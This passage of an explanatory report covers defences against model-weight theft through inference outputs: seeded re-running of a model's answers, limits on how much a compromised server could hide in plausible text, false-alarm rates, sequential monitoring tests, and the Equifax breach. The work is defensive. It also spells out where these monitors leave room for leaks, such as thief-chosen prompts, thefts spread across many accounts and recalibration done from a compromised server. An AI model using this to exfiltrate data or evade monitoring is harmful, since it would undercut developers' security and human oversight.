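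If an intruder matches the model's distribution exactly, knowing the request alone doesn't help a defender detect hidden data, because the answer is a plausible reply to that request. It would help to also know the seed, the starting value from which a computer generates the numbers used to choose among possible tokens, because it determines which plausible reply the model should have given. A defender with the request and a trustworthy record of the seed can predict most of the answer, which leaves far less entropy in which to hide anything.

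## Can re-running the model's answers narrow the hidden channel?

In inference verification, a defender re-runs the model with the same request and seed to check whether the server sent the answer it should have.

### How a seed determines an answer

Software called the sampler picks each token using the probabilities the model assigns. A common method lays the tokens end to end along a line from 0 to 1, each with a length equal to its probability. The sampler then draws a number between 0 and 1 and picks the token at that point on the line. In the earlier example of "the quick brown", "fox" covers the line from 0 to 0.7, "dog" from 0.7 to 0.8 and "cat" from 0.8 to 0.85. A draw of 0.4 gives "fox", and a draw of 0.75 gives "dog".

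A formula computes the draws from the seed, so anyone with the same model, settings and seed should get the same tokens. Another common method, Gumbel-Max, is just as repeatable. It adds a seeded random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total.

The seed is most useful when the text is hard to predict. If a customer asks for a list of random numbers, nobody can tell from reading the answer whether the numbers encode stolen weights, but a verifier with the seed can re-run the model to find out which numbers it should have produced.

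### The check, step by step

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Prevent Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose the following procedure:

1. A gateway between the inference server and the customers logs every request and answer, along with the seed and the versions of the model and code.
2. A separate verification server picks a random sample of the logged answers, which the inference server can't predict.
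3. The verification server runs a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the seed prescribes at each position.
4. It compares these tokens with the ones the customer received, and the security team reviews any large discrepancies.

The verification server gives the model the request and the finished answer together, and the model calculates the probabilities at every position based on the text that was actually sent. A mismatch at one position therefore doesn't affect the comparison at the next. If the server generated the answer again from scratch, a single different token would change everything after it.

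The verifier can read a whole answer in one pass through the model, whereas writing it takes a pass for every token. Rinberg and colleagues estimate that reading a text is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it. The verifier also has to reread the request, so the speed advantage is smaller for agents' work, where inputs are long and outputs are short.

The sample can be small, however many answers the service sends. If 1% of answers carry hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. A 99% chance of including at least 100 requires a sample of 12,460.

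To send out a 1 TB file, a thief would have to alter at least 500 million answers of 1,000 tokens each. A verifier that checked one answer in a million would therefore expect to find the first altered one after the thief had sent about 2 GB. But an encryption key fits in a single answer, which a random sample would almost certainly miss.

These figures assume that the verifier recognises an altered answer when it checks one. That is difficult because honest answers don't always match either.

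### Why honest runs differ

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits. Adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which it rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they add very long lists of numbers. The order depends on the type of chip and on how many requests the server processes together, which changes from moment to moment.

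The resulting errors are tiny, and the model usually still picks the same token. But if two tokens are nearly tied, an error can change which one it picks. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, an error may also change which sub-networks are used, and so grow larger.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) report in *DiFR* that Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters and got 80 different answers, even though the sampler always chose the most likely token. Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt 1,000 times to OpenAI's 4o-mini with a fixed seed and mapped where the answers split. About 95% of the points they mapped had only one continuation. This overstates the consistency somewhat, because a point that only one answer reached can't show a split. When they ran Llama-3.1-8B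 on their own machines, the figure was 99.8%, which suggests that much of the variation comes from how a large service runs its models.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) compared honest answers from four open models with a trusted re-run and found that between 0.4% and 1.75% of tokens differed. The rate was roughly 10 to 40% where the two leading tokens were closest to a tie, and below 0.1% where the gap between them was widest. A mismatch is therefore suspicious mainly when the gap is wide.

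The two mixture-of-experts models had three to four times the mismatch rate of the other two. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues consider the sub-networks a plausible cause, but the comparison can't confirm this because it covers only four models, which also differ in other ways. They recommend measuring the noise separately for each deployment.

### Telling noise from altered inference

Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a verifier can distinguish harmless noise from a real change in how a model runs. For each of three open models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, they generated about a million tokens in each of nine set-ups. Some set-ups differed only in ways a customer would accept, such as the type of chip. Others had a deliberate fault, such as weights rounded to 4 bits, the wrong seed, or a slightly higher temperature, which makes the model pick words more randomly.

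For each token sent, the verifier measured how far that token fell behind the one the verifier would have picked with the same seed. This gap is zero if the two tokens match, and the verifier averaged it over a batch of tokens.

With the two 8-billion-parameter models, 100 to 500 tokens were enough to detect a large fault, such as 4-bit weights or a wrong seed, at a false positive rate of 1%. Subtler faults took about 1,000 to 5,000 tokens, because more than 95% of the tokens often still match, and a matching token is no evidence of a fault.

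Results were weaker for Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When the honest examples came from two types of chip, the average could not reliably separate a temperature of 1.1 from the correct 1.0. When the verifier used the same hardware and software as the server, the average could separate them within a few thousand tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also found that a different software package, from the company Hugging Face, produced as much variation on this model as one of the deliberate faults. They left that package out of the main honest baseline. The defender therefore partly decides what counts as honest noise, and a developer that standardises its machines can enforce a tighter limit.

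A perplexity filter, like the one Karvonen proposed in 2024, doesn't use the seed. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = 2^(average number of bits per token)

Chat text at 1.4 bits per token has a perplexity of about 2.6, while tokens chosen uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 65,536 would have a perplexity of 65,536. The filter therefore easily catches a thief who sends raw weights as gibberish, but not one who hides data in plausible text. Perplexity also depends on the subject. A list of random numbers has a higher perplexity than a list of consecutive ones, even if neither hides data.

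Karvonen and colleagues compared their check with cross-entropy, which is the logarithm of perplexity. Cross-entropy needed about 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect some faults, including coarser weights. When they adjusted a faulty model so that its average cross-entropy looked normal, cross-entropy did little better than chance, while the seeded check still worked. However, cross-entropy detected the small temperature change that the seeded average missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B. They recommend running several such measures side by side, since all of them take little extra compute once the verifier has re-run the model.

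They also tested a check on the model's internal calculations, which detected 4-bit weights from only two tokens. It is less useful against theft because it shows only that the right model processed the text, not that the model generated it. A compromised server could send any text and still report the correct calculations.

These experiments are indirect evidence about theft. A faulty server doesn't try to look honest, but a thief does.

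### Counting what a verifier would accept

Rinberg and colleagues asked how many different tokens the verifier would accept at each position. That number limits how much data a thief could hide in the output by any method, so they did not try to guess which method a thief would use.

The verifier scores each token by its fixed-seed sampling likelihood, an estimate of the probability that an honest server with that seed would have sent that token, allowing for noise. Suppose the boundary between "fox" and "dog" after "the quick brown" is at 0.7, the seed gives a draw of 0.69, and noise typically shifts the result by 0.01. Then "fox" scores about 84%, "dog" about 16%, and "cat" practically zero. If the draw is 0.4 instead, "fox" scores almost 100%.

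The defender then sets a minimum score. With a minimum of 1%, the verifier accepts "fox" or "dog" in the first case but only "fox" in the second. The most a thief can hide at any position is:

hidden bits ≤ log₂(number of tokens the verifier accepts)

A position where the verifier would accept only one token can hide 0 bits, while two acceptable tokens allow 1 bit and four allow 2 bits. If the verifier accepted two tokens at 2 positions in every 100 and one token everywhere else, the average would be 0.02 bits per token, a seventieth of the 1.4 bits that ordinary chat can hide. Raising the minimum score would lower this further, but the verifier would reject more honest tokens.

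### The security game and its theorems

Rinberg and colleagues express the problem as a game. A compromised server receives a random string of n bits, which stands for the weights, and has to pass it to an accomplice in an answer that the verifier doesn't flag. The thief wins if the accomplice recovers the whole string. A verifier is secure if it rarely flags honest answers and if no thief's chance of winning is much higher than 2^(−n), the chance of guessing the string.

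Their most general theorem holds even if both the server and the accomplice know the seed. Suppose the verifier accepts an answer only if honest sampling would produce it with probability at least 2^(−rL), where L is the answer's length in tokens. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most 2^(rL) such answers, and choosing among them conveys at most r bits per token. At r = 0.08, a 500-token answer conveys at most 40 bits, and the chance that it correctly conveys a 100-bit string is at most 2^(−60).

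The theorem is much less informative about false alarms. Its formula guarantees a false positive rate below 100% only if r exceeds the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 16 bits per token. A limit that loose would stop almost nothing, so the false positive rate at a useful limit has to be measured.

Two more theorems give stronger limits if the accomplice doesn't know the seed. Both require each token's random numbers to depend on the text so far through a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. The server then can't predict where the near-ties will fall.

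The more demanding theorem also requires a trusted machine to release each token's random numbers only after the server has committed to the previous token. The seed has to be longer than the answer, so that the answer can't reveal it. The other theorem lets the server request random numbers more freely, but limits the number of requests for an answer of a given length. A developer could enforce this by requiring the server to write at a minimum speed, so that it has no time to search many drafts for one with unusually many near-ties. The limit on the hidden channel is then roughly the share of positions with a choice, multiplied by log₂ of the number of choices.

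Rinberg and colleagues say it is unclear how anyone would hide data unless the accomplice knew the seed, so real leaks might fall well below these limits. They expect the extra calculations to take little computing power compared with running the model, though the system would need careful engineering.

### What the experiment found

Rinberg and colleagues applied the method to four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. The models answered 500 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real chatbot conversations, with up to 500 tokens per answer. The researchers counted how many tokens the verifier would have accepted at each position, without staging an actual theft.

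The verifier classed a token as safe if its score was high enough. It classed a low-scoring token as suspicious if the token was among the model's eight or so most likely choices before the seed was applied, and as dangerous otherwise. This worked better than using the score alone. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, it limited the information a thief could extract to less than 0.5% of the maximum, which Rinberg and colleagues describe as slowing a theft by at least 200 times. In separate tests, prompts of 4,000 to 12,000 tokens weakened the results slightly.

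The paper gives two false positive rates for this result. The abstract gives a rate below 10⁻², or 1%, while the list of contributions gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because the graphs plot this rate in percent. The rate is the share of honest tokens, not answers, that are rated dangerous. If these errors were independent, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one at a rate of 0.01%, compared with more than 99% at a rate of 1%.

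The 0.5% is a share of the maximum a token could carry if the thief could send any token in the vocabulary, which is about 16 bits, so it equals about 0.08 bits per token. The table applies this rate to a 1 TB model and a service that sends 1 TB of text, or 500 billion tokens, a day. It assumes that the thief's accomplices receive every answer.

| What the thief has to get past | Bits per token | Hidden data per day | Time to send 1 TB |
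|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 1 TB | 1 day |
| A perfect test of whether text looks like ordinary chat | 1.4 | 88 GB | 11 days |
| Verification, at the reported limit | 0.08 | 5 GB | 200 days |

Verification slows theft by 200 times only relative to a thief who sends gibberish, which a simple filter could catch. It slows a thief who already has to write natural text by a factor of about 18. This factor is approximate because the 1.4 bits per token come from different models and conversations. In Fabien Roger's early compression test, the text was more predictable, at less than 1 bit per token, which would reduce the factor to below 13.

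The limit of 200 days depends on the traffic and the size of the stolen copy. If the copy were five to ten times smaller, the theft would take 20 to 40 days. At the 9.2 TB a day estimated for Google's APIs, stealing a 3 TB model would take about 65 days. If the accomplices received only 1% of a 1 TB daily output, stealing even a copy ten times smaller would take more than five years.

The main result also depends on how the defender treats suspicious tokens. Choosing freely among eight tokens conveys 3 bits, or 19% of the maximum, so the 0.5% limit can hold only if the defender restricts how often suspicious tokens appear. The main graph covers only settings where fewer than 0.5% of tokens are rated suspicious, but a compromised server won't stay below that share unless someone enforces it. Rinberg and colleagues leave each developer to decide how to combine the evidence.

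Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues showed why this rule matters by simulating leaks of an estimated 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08 in the headline result. An alarm based only on dangerous tokens detected none of these leaks, while a monitor that combined weaker evidence over many answers detected all of them.

### Requests that a thief chooses

The experiment measured an average over ordinary prompts, but an accomplice can choose which prompts to send. Some prompts probably produce many more near-ties than others, leaving more room for hidden data. Rinberg and colleagues call the effect of hostile prompts an open question and acknowledge that a motivated thief could look for the best prompts and settings. The general theorem still applies to such prompts, but the measured 0.5% may not hold for them.

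A developer can limit the damage by restricting the settings customers may change. The verifier could also calculate how much hidden data each answer it checks could hold, and look for accounts whose requests regularly leave room for a lot of it. Rinberg and colleagues suggest slowing down users or machines in proportion to the number of suspicious tokens they produce.

The largest model in these experiments had about 32 billion parameters, while leading models have trillions. Nobody has published comparable measurements for models that large on a busy commercial service, where noise could be higher or lower.

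### Protecting the verifier and the seed

The defender has to trust the verification server, but it is easier to protect than the inference server because it doesn't have to answer customers quickly. It can run simpler code and stay offline most of the time, and separate teams could run several independent copies. Someone could also steal the weights from it, but it needs to send out only its verdicts, so its cap on outgoing data can be extremely low.

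The log needs protection too. Rinberg and colleagues suggest storing a cryptographic fingerprint of each entry and having several systems keep copies, so that an intruder would have to compromise all of them to rewrite the record unnoticed.

The inference server must not choose the seeds, because it could pass on information through that choice while every answer still matched its seed. A trusted machine therefore has to generate each seed, tie it to one request, and limit retries. The paper is inconsistent about whether customers can choose seeds. Its threat model lets an outside attacker set the seed, but an appendix rules this out. A seed chosen by a customer can't carry the server's secrets, but the accomplice then knows the seed, so the two stronger theorems no longer apply.

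Cryptography could in principle replace the trusted verifier, since a server can produce a mathematical proof that it ran the right model. But producing these proofs is still too slow. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) put the time at hundreds of seconds per request for models with billions of parameters, and propose checking samples instead.

Another option is to remove the noise. Software can make a model's calculations identical from run to run, as long as the hardware and software stay the same. The verifier could then demand an exact match, and any altered answer it checked would fail. The developer would still need the trusted log, the verifier and the secret sample. A company that uses several types of chip would also still have some noise to allow for.

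### Faster ways of generating text

Rinberg et al. and Karvonen et al. both tested ordinary generation, in which one model writes one token at a time. Many services instead use speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them all at once. This often makes generation 1.5 to 2.5 times as fast.

In some versions, the large model accepts only the token it would have chosen itself, which leaves little extra room for hidden data. In others, it accepts any draft token that is likely enough, so more tokens are legitimate at each position and a thief can hide more data. The verifier could remove some of this extra room by re-running the small model too, but it would have to reproduce the developer's exact method.

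Small differences in software can disrupt the comparison. For example, some programs skip the random draw when only one token is possible. If the server skips that draw but the verifier makes it, their random numbers will differ from then on, and the verifier may flag honest tokens.

For samplers that are hard to analyse, Karvonen and colleagues suggest adding small random errors to the model's scores, repeating the sampling about 1,000 times, and counting how often the token that was sent comes up. Both their group and Rinberg and colleagues outline ways to extend verification to speculative decoding, but neither measured how much hidden data would get through.

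## How do false alarms limit what can be detected?

A verifier can re-run an answer and score how well each token matches the one the seed should produce, but the defender still has to decide which scores justify an alarm. Unaltered answers vastly outnumber altered ones, so even a detector that rarely makes mistakes can raise far more false alarms than real ones.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose that a service sends 10 million answers a day and a detector checks them all, with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000. It flags about 1,000 harmless answers a day. If 100 answers carry stolen data and the detector catches 90 of them, only about 8% of its alarms are real:

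share of alarms that are real = 90 ÷ (90 + 1,000) ≈ 8%

Catching all 100 would raise this share only to 9%. Reducing the false positive rate helps much more:

| False positive rate | Harmless answers flagged per day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.09% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 47% |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 | 90% |

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical small computer network that produces 1 million log records and suffers two intrusions a day, with each intrusion leaving traces in ten records. Even if a detector catches every intrusion, it needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are real. Detectors of the time that looked for unusual behaviour had false positive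 rates at least ten times too high.

Axelsson assumed that staff would tolerate alarms if half of them were real. Even this was probably optimistic, because studies of power stations and paper mills suggested that most operators would stop trusting a system with that many false alarms.

### Why unusual traffic is usually innocent

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why security teams rarely used machine learning to find attacks in live networks, although it worked well in other fields. One reason they gave was that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding something new. Normal network traffic also varies enormously, good training data is scarce, and every mistake takes up an analyst's time. Even when a detector correctly picks out something unusual, the analyst has to work out whether it is an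 attack.

Re-running a model's answers avoids some of these problems. The verifier can calculate which token the server should have sent, so it doesn't have to learn what normal text looks like. The developer can also produce as much honest training data as it needs by running the model on machines it trusts.

A mismatch can still have an innocent cause. Karvonen and colleagues' check reacts to wrong settings as well as to tampering, and Rinberg and colleagues count finding software bugs as a benefit of theirs. If a developer misconfigures its servers ten times a year and a thief strikes once in ten years, misconfiguration will cause about 99% of the alarms that correctly report a mismatch. Staff still have some reason to investigate these alarms, because a faulty server may be giving customers worse answers.

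Security analysts call a correct alarm with a legitimate explanation a benign trigger. The 21 practitioners interviewed by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) attributed most of their apparent false positives to benign triggers. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied an American supercomputing centre whose network monitor raised 115 million alerts in four years, or 24,000 to 134,000 a day, for a security team of nine. About 49% of the alerts were benign triggers, at least 27% were attacks that failed, and 0.01% were connected to successful attacks.

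The monitor's network alerts also could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks during those four years. A stricter alarm would have reduced the team's workload but might have missed more attacks.

Recent surveys suggest that this overload is common. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) reports that two-thirds of security teams can't keep up with their alerts, and that many organisations leave nearly half of their alerts uninvestigated. The *SANS 2025 Detection and Response Survey* (Lemon, 2025) also found that false positives were the leading burden.

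### Why a fixed threshold eventually fails

If each honest answer has a probability f of triggering a false alarm, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n answers is:

P(false alarm) = 1 − (1 − f)^n

A detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of raising at least one false alarm in 10,000 answers and a 99% chance in 46,000. A service that checked 10 million answers a day would have a false alarm about every 86 seconds. A stricter threshold would only delay the first false alarm, and the detector would miss more altered answers.

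A defender against weight theft can wait for weak evidence to build up, because the theft can't happen in a single answer. At the 0.08 bits per token that verification might allow, a 1,000-token answer can hide only 10 bytes, so stealing a 1 TB model would take 100 billion answers. Waiting doesn't protect a password or an encryption key, which fits in a few answers at most.

In the example above, honest traffic produces about 1,000 flags a day, and random variation typically moves that number by about 32. The detector also catches 90 altered answers a day, which raises the total to 1,090. That is suspicious but could be chance. Over ten days, the total rises from 10,000 to 10,900, while random variation is about 100. Nobody can tell which individual flags are real, but the excess is nine times the typical variation. Comparing totals this way works only if the defender knows the normal rate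 precisely, because a harmless change that made false positives 9% more common would look the same.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) shows how much combining evidence can help detect attacks in a simulated company network. Rules that judged each event alone found 73% of attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day. When limited to 100 false alarms a day, they found 1%. A system that combined weak signals about the same person or machine found 49% of attacks with at most ten false alarms a day. Canale considers positive results like this a best case because the simulated network had unusually complete logs.

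Adding up flags alone does not solve the problem of repeated testing. If staff check the running total every day and raise an alarm whenever it is two standard deviations above normal, honest traffic will eventually trigger an alarm by chance. A sequential test instead sets a limit on false alarms for the whole monitoring period, however often staff check.

### How long a sequential test takes

The classic sequential test, which Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, starts with a score of 1. After each observation, it multiplies the score by:

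probability of the observation under theft ÷ probability of the observation under honest operation

Take the earlier example of a fair coin that interference causes to land heads 51% of the time. Each head multiplies the score by 1.02, and each tail multiplies it by 0.98. If the coin is fair, the chance that the score ever reaches a threshold A is at most 1 in A. If the coin is biased, the score tends to grow, and the average wait for an alarm is roughly:

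observations needed ≈ ln A ÷ D

Here D is the divergence per observation between altered and honest traffic, averaged over altered traffic instead of honest traffic. The two averages are nearly equal for small changes. The table applies the formula to the coin.

| Share of heads | Alarm threshold A | Chance of ever raising a false alarm | Average tosses before the alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 200 | at most 0.5% | 26,000 |
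| 51% | 20,000 | at most 0.005% | 50,000 |
| 50.5% | 200 | at most 0.5% | 106,000 |

Making the alarm 100 times stricter less than doubles the delay, because the delay depends on the logarithm of the threshold. Halving the bias quadruples the delay. A defender who combines evidence this way can therefore keep false alarms very rare, but has to wait much longer to detect a faint leak.

Later tests, beginning with one E. S. Page published in 1954, adapt this method to a change that starts at an unknown time. They restart whenever the evidence points towards honest operation, so a long honest period doesn't delay a later alarm. The same formula gives their delay, but A now sets the average time between false alarms, because a test that keeps restarting will eventually raise one.

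### Evidence that multiplies with each answer

Wald's test requires the defender to specify what theft looks like. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues use a sequential test called an e-process, and their version needs only an upper limit on how often honest answers look suspicious.

Depending on the model, 41 to 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch with the re-run, so a mismatch alone isn't enough to count as suspicious. Because near-ties between tokens cause most of these mismatches, the monitor looks for ones where the leading token was further ahead. It uses seven different minimum gaps, keeps a separate score for each, and averages the scores. This avoids having to guess in advance which gap will reveal a theft.

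Each score starts at 1 and changes after every answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × (A − q))

In this formula, A is 1 if the answer is suspicious and 0 if it isn't, q is the upper limit on the honest rate, and λ controls how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor sets λ based only on earlier answers.

Suppose that at most 5% of honest answers are suspicious, and λ is at its maximum, which is 10 in this case. A suspicious answer then multiplies the score by 10.5, and an ordinary one halves it. If exactly 5% of answers are suspicious, the average multiplier is 1:

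0.05 × 10.5 + 0.95 × 0.5 = 1

The monitor is like a gambler who bets that the server is dishonest. If the server is honest, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the gambler's expected money never exceeds the starting amount. The chance of ever multiplying that amount by 200 is then at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%, by a theorem that Jean Ville published in 1939.

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues set the alarm at 200, which limits the chance of a false alarm to 0.5% if q is not too low. They allow another 0.5% for the possibility that misleading calibration data made q too low. The total chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

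### What the experiment found

Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested the monitor on four open models. For each model, they used 125 honest answers to choose the gaps and another 125 to estimate the honest rates. They then built 1,000 streams of 250 answers by drawing repeatedly from a separate set of 250.

In the simpler attack setting, where the intruder didn't know the seed, the monitor raised an alarm on every altered stream, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, and on none of the honest ones. The last column of the table estimates how much hidden data had left by then, calculated as the median delay times the estimated leak per token times the average length of an honest answer.

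| Model | Honest answers with a mismatch | Median answers before the alarm | Hidden data sent by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 41% | 6 | 130 bits |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 87% | 10 | 500 bits |
| Qwen3-32B | 79% | 9 | 740 bits |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 75% | 14 | 470 bits |

These amounts are all below 100 bytes, which is negligible for a 1 TB model. But on three of the four models, they exceed the 256 bits of a typical encryption key.

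The experiment assumes that the verifier checks every answer. If the verifier checked only one answer in a million and the thief altered every answer, the thief would send a million times as much before the alarm, up to about 92 MB. That is about 0.01% of a 1 TB model.

For comparison, Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested an alarm that used the earlier classifier by Rinberg and colleagues and went off at the first token rated dangerous. It flagged at least 98% of the honest streams. This is about what we should expect, because a stream contains roughly 50,000 to 110,000 tokens, and a false positive rate of 0.01% per token would produce 5 to 11 false alarms. Rinberg and colleagues never proposed this rule, so the comparison shows that a single token rated dangerous is a poor reason for an alarm, but it doesn't show that the classifier is useless.

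In a harder setting with a better-informed intruder, some very slow leaks went undetected within 250 answers.

The good results in the simpler setting depend on keeping the seed secret from the compromised server, for example by running the sampler on a separate, isolated machine. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume the seed would stay secret if an intruder controlled the whole server.

### How far the results carry over

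Like the earlier verification tests, the experiment used fairly small models, and ran one request at a time. A busy service processes many requests together, which adds rounding noise. Calibration would account for this noise, but the monitor might then detect less. In the harder setting, detection was weakest on the two models with the most honest mismatches at wide gaps.

The 1,000 honest streams are also weaker evidence than 1,000 independent ones would be, because each model's streams all came from the same 250 answers. They show that the order of those answers doesn't affect the result, but not how the monitor would behave over a million new answers. For longer periods, a developer has to rely on the mathematical guarantee and its assumptions.

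The altered streams contained hidden data starting with the first answer, but a real monitor might process months of honest traffic before a theft began. The published rule sets λ using the average of all earlier answers, so a long honest history would delay detection. The developer could restart the monitor regularly or give recent answers more weight, as some other sequential tests do, though frequent restarts would cause more false alarms.

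A small calibration sample also makes hidden data harder to detect. If the sample has 125 honest answers and none look suspicious, the monitor still has to allow for about 5.6% of honest answers being flagged. If it watches the whole service and only 1% of answers carry hidden data, the increase in flagged answers may be too small to notice. A larger sample would lower this allowance, but not below the true rate at which honest answers are flagged.

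A developer can avoid diluting the evidence by monitoring each account separately. But with a million accounts and an alarm threshold of 200, up to 5,000 honest accounts might eventually trigger false alarms. Raising the threshold to 200 million would reduce the chance of any false alarm to 0.5%, assuming no calibration errors. The detection delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold, so detection would take only about 3.6 times as long, or roughly 50 checked answers instead of 14.

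Monitoring each account separately would still miss a thief who spread the theft thinly over many accounts. Rinberg and colleagues point out that the defender doesn't know in advance whether the evidence will be concentrated in one account, one machine or one part of each answer, so no single way of grouping the evidence is always right. A developer could run several monitors at once, grouped by account, by machine and over the whole service, and divide the permitted false alarm rate among them.

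### When users change their behaviour

The guarantee holds only if live traffic resembles the calibration traffic. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues require the same model, hardware, software and mixture of requests, and they warn that changing any of these may require recalibration.

Suppose that 5% of honest chat answers and 15% of honest coding answers look suspicious. If coding makes up 10% of the traffic, the overall rate is 6%, and the developer might set the upper limit at 8%. If coding then grows to half of the traffic, the honest rate rises to 10%. The monitor would probably raise a false alarm within a few thousand answers, even though nobody had tampered with anything. The 1% limit doesn't cover this case, because it applies only while the honest rate stays within the upper limit.

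Calibrating separately for chat and coding would prevent this alarm. It would also help against an accomplice who chooses unusual requests, if the calibration covers such requests.

Honest token mismatches may be more common in unpredictable text, so a single threshold can produce too many false alarms there and too few in predictable text. In a companion paper, *A conformal layer for fixed-seed LLM inference verification* (2026), Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues even out the false alarm rate by calibrating separately for different levels of entropy.

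The companion paper adds a test of whole answers. Conformal methods generally rank a new score among scores from known honest examples. With 250 honest answers, the strongest possible result is that the new answer looks worse than all of them, which happens by chance about 1 time in 251. The test controls the error rate for a single check, so it is better suited to a one-off audit than to continuous monitoring.

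When recalibrating, the developer has to collect the new data from a server that it knows is uncompromised. If an intruder already controls the server, the recalibrated monitor will treat the leak as normal. A safer way to match the calibration to current demand would be to run a sample of recent requests on trusted machines with the same hardware, software and workload as the live service.

Each recalibration also adds another chance of a false alarm. If a developer recalibrates and restarts the monitor every week, limiting the chance of a false alarm to 1% each time, it should expect at most one about every two years. By comparison, the supercomputing centre's team had at least 24,000 alerts a day.

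### Automatic cut-off or human review

The faster data is leaving, the less time a developer has to investigate. Under a cap of 1 TB a day, an intruder who uses the whole allowance takes 42 GB an hour, about 4% of a 1 TB model. If verification limits hidden data to 5 GB a day, an intruder can take at most 15 GB, or 1.5% of the model, during a three-day investigation. An automatic cut-off therefore makes sense for large, obvious leaks, while people usually have time to review fainter signs.

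Lemon's survey suggests that many teams would be too slow to manually stop a theft that takes only hours. 3% of organisations said they typically contain a confirmed threat within seconds, 40% within minutes and 38% within hours, while 13% said they need up to a day or longer.

Even so, the share of organisations with fully automated responses fell from 16% in 2024 to 13% in 2025. Lemon suggests that organisations are wary of false positives and of disrupting the business. Another 66% automate part of the response. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe how the supercomputing centre automatically blocks the internet addresses behind some of its alerts.

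An AI developer could make a similar compromise by automating the responses that do little harm if the alarm is false. Removing one server out of 10,000 reduces capacity by 0.01% until the server is inspected and returned, and slowing down a suspicious account affects one customer. It is better for a person to decide whether to disconnect the whole service, unless the amount of outgoing data alone proves that something is wrong. A shutdown affects every customer, and if it were automatic, an intruder who learned to trigger false alarms could use it to take the service offline.

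AI models can help with the review, but the base-rate problem applies to them too. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real alerts in a test and correctly dismissed 46 of 50 false ones. At the supercomputing centre, where about one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack, failing to dismiss the same 8% of false alerts would leave about 800 of them for each real one.

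A model can also dismiss a real attack. In Canale's simulation, AI review removed 90% of the false alarms it received, but also 31 to 44% of the attacks. Canale got better results by sending the highest-risk alerts straight to human analysts and letting the model close others only when it was highly confident. With Google's Gemini 4 as the reviewer, the complete system found 61% of attacks with 5.8 false alarms a day, and the model dismissed none of the 25 attacks it reviewed. In three new simulations, the system found 57% of attacks and the model dismissed four. The system found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had not used to tune it.

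## What do recorded data thefts show about volume and time to discovery?

In 2017, thieves copied personal data out of the network of Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, for about 76 days before anyone noticed. The company's monitor wasn't working, whereas detection experiments assume a working one. Thefts like this show how long copying can continue in practice, although the networks were very different from a capped inference server.

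### Equifax's broken monitor

The US Government Accountability Office's *Data Protection* (2018) reports that thieves began taking data from Equifax on 13 May 2017 and that the company discovered the theft on 29 July. By then they had accessed the records of at least 145.5 million people in the United States and nearly 1 million elsewhere.

Equifax had a device to inspect network traffic for malicious activity. The digital certificate it needed to read encrypted traffic had expired about ten months before the breach, so that traffic passed through uninspected. On 29 July an administrator replaced the certificate during routine checks. Inspection resumed, and the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion. Equifax took the affected website offline the next day.

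Detection was therefore very unlikely for 76 days and then almost certain. Brown and colleagues' formula for a thief's chance of success, (1 − p)^T, assumes that the daily chance of detection, p, stays the same. Against a working monitor with even a 5% chance of catching them each day, the thieves would have had only a 2% chance of lasting 76 days. A developer who relies on a monitor's test results should also allow for the possibility that the monitor isn't running. If staff regularly sent out harmless data that should trigger the alarm, they would discover a fault like Equifax's much sooner.

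Equifax's device let traffic through when it failed. An egress cap could fail the same way if the counter stopped counting while the cable kept carrying data. A counter that cuts the connection when it fails is safer, because customers would report the outage within minutes.

GAO doesn't give the volume in bytes. If each person's record were 1,000 bytes (about 150 words), the total would be about 146 GB, or 1.9 GB a day. Stealing a 1 TB model in the same 76 days would require 13 GB a day, about seven times as much.

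Equifax also did not limit how often someone could query its databases. The thieves ran about 9,000 queries, many more than normal operations needed. A query limit would have worked somewhat like an egress cap, slowing the theft even while inspection was off.

### Volumes that only the thieves reported

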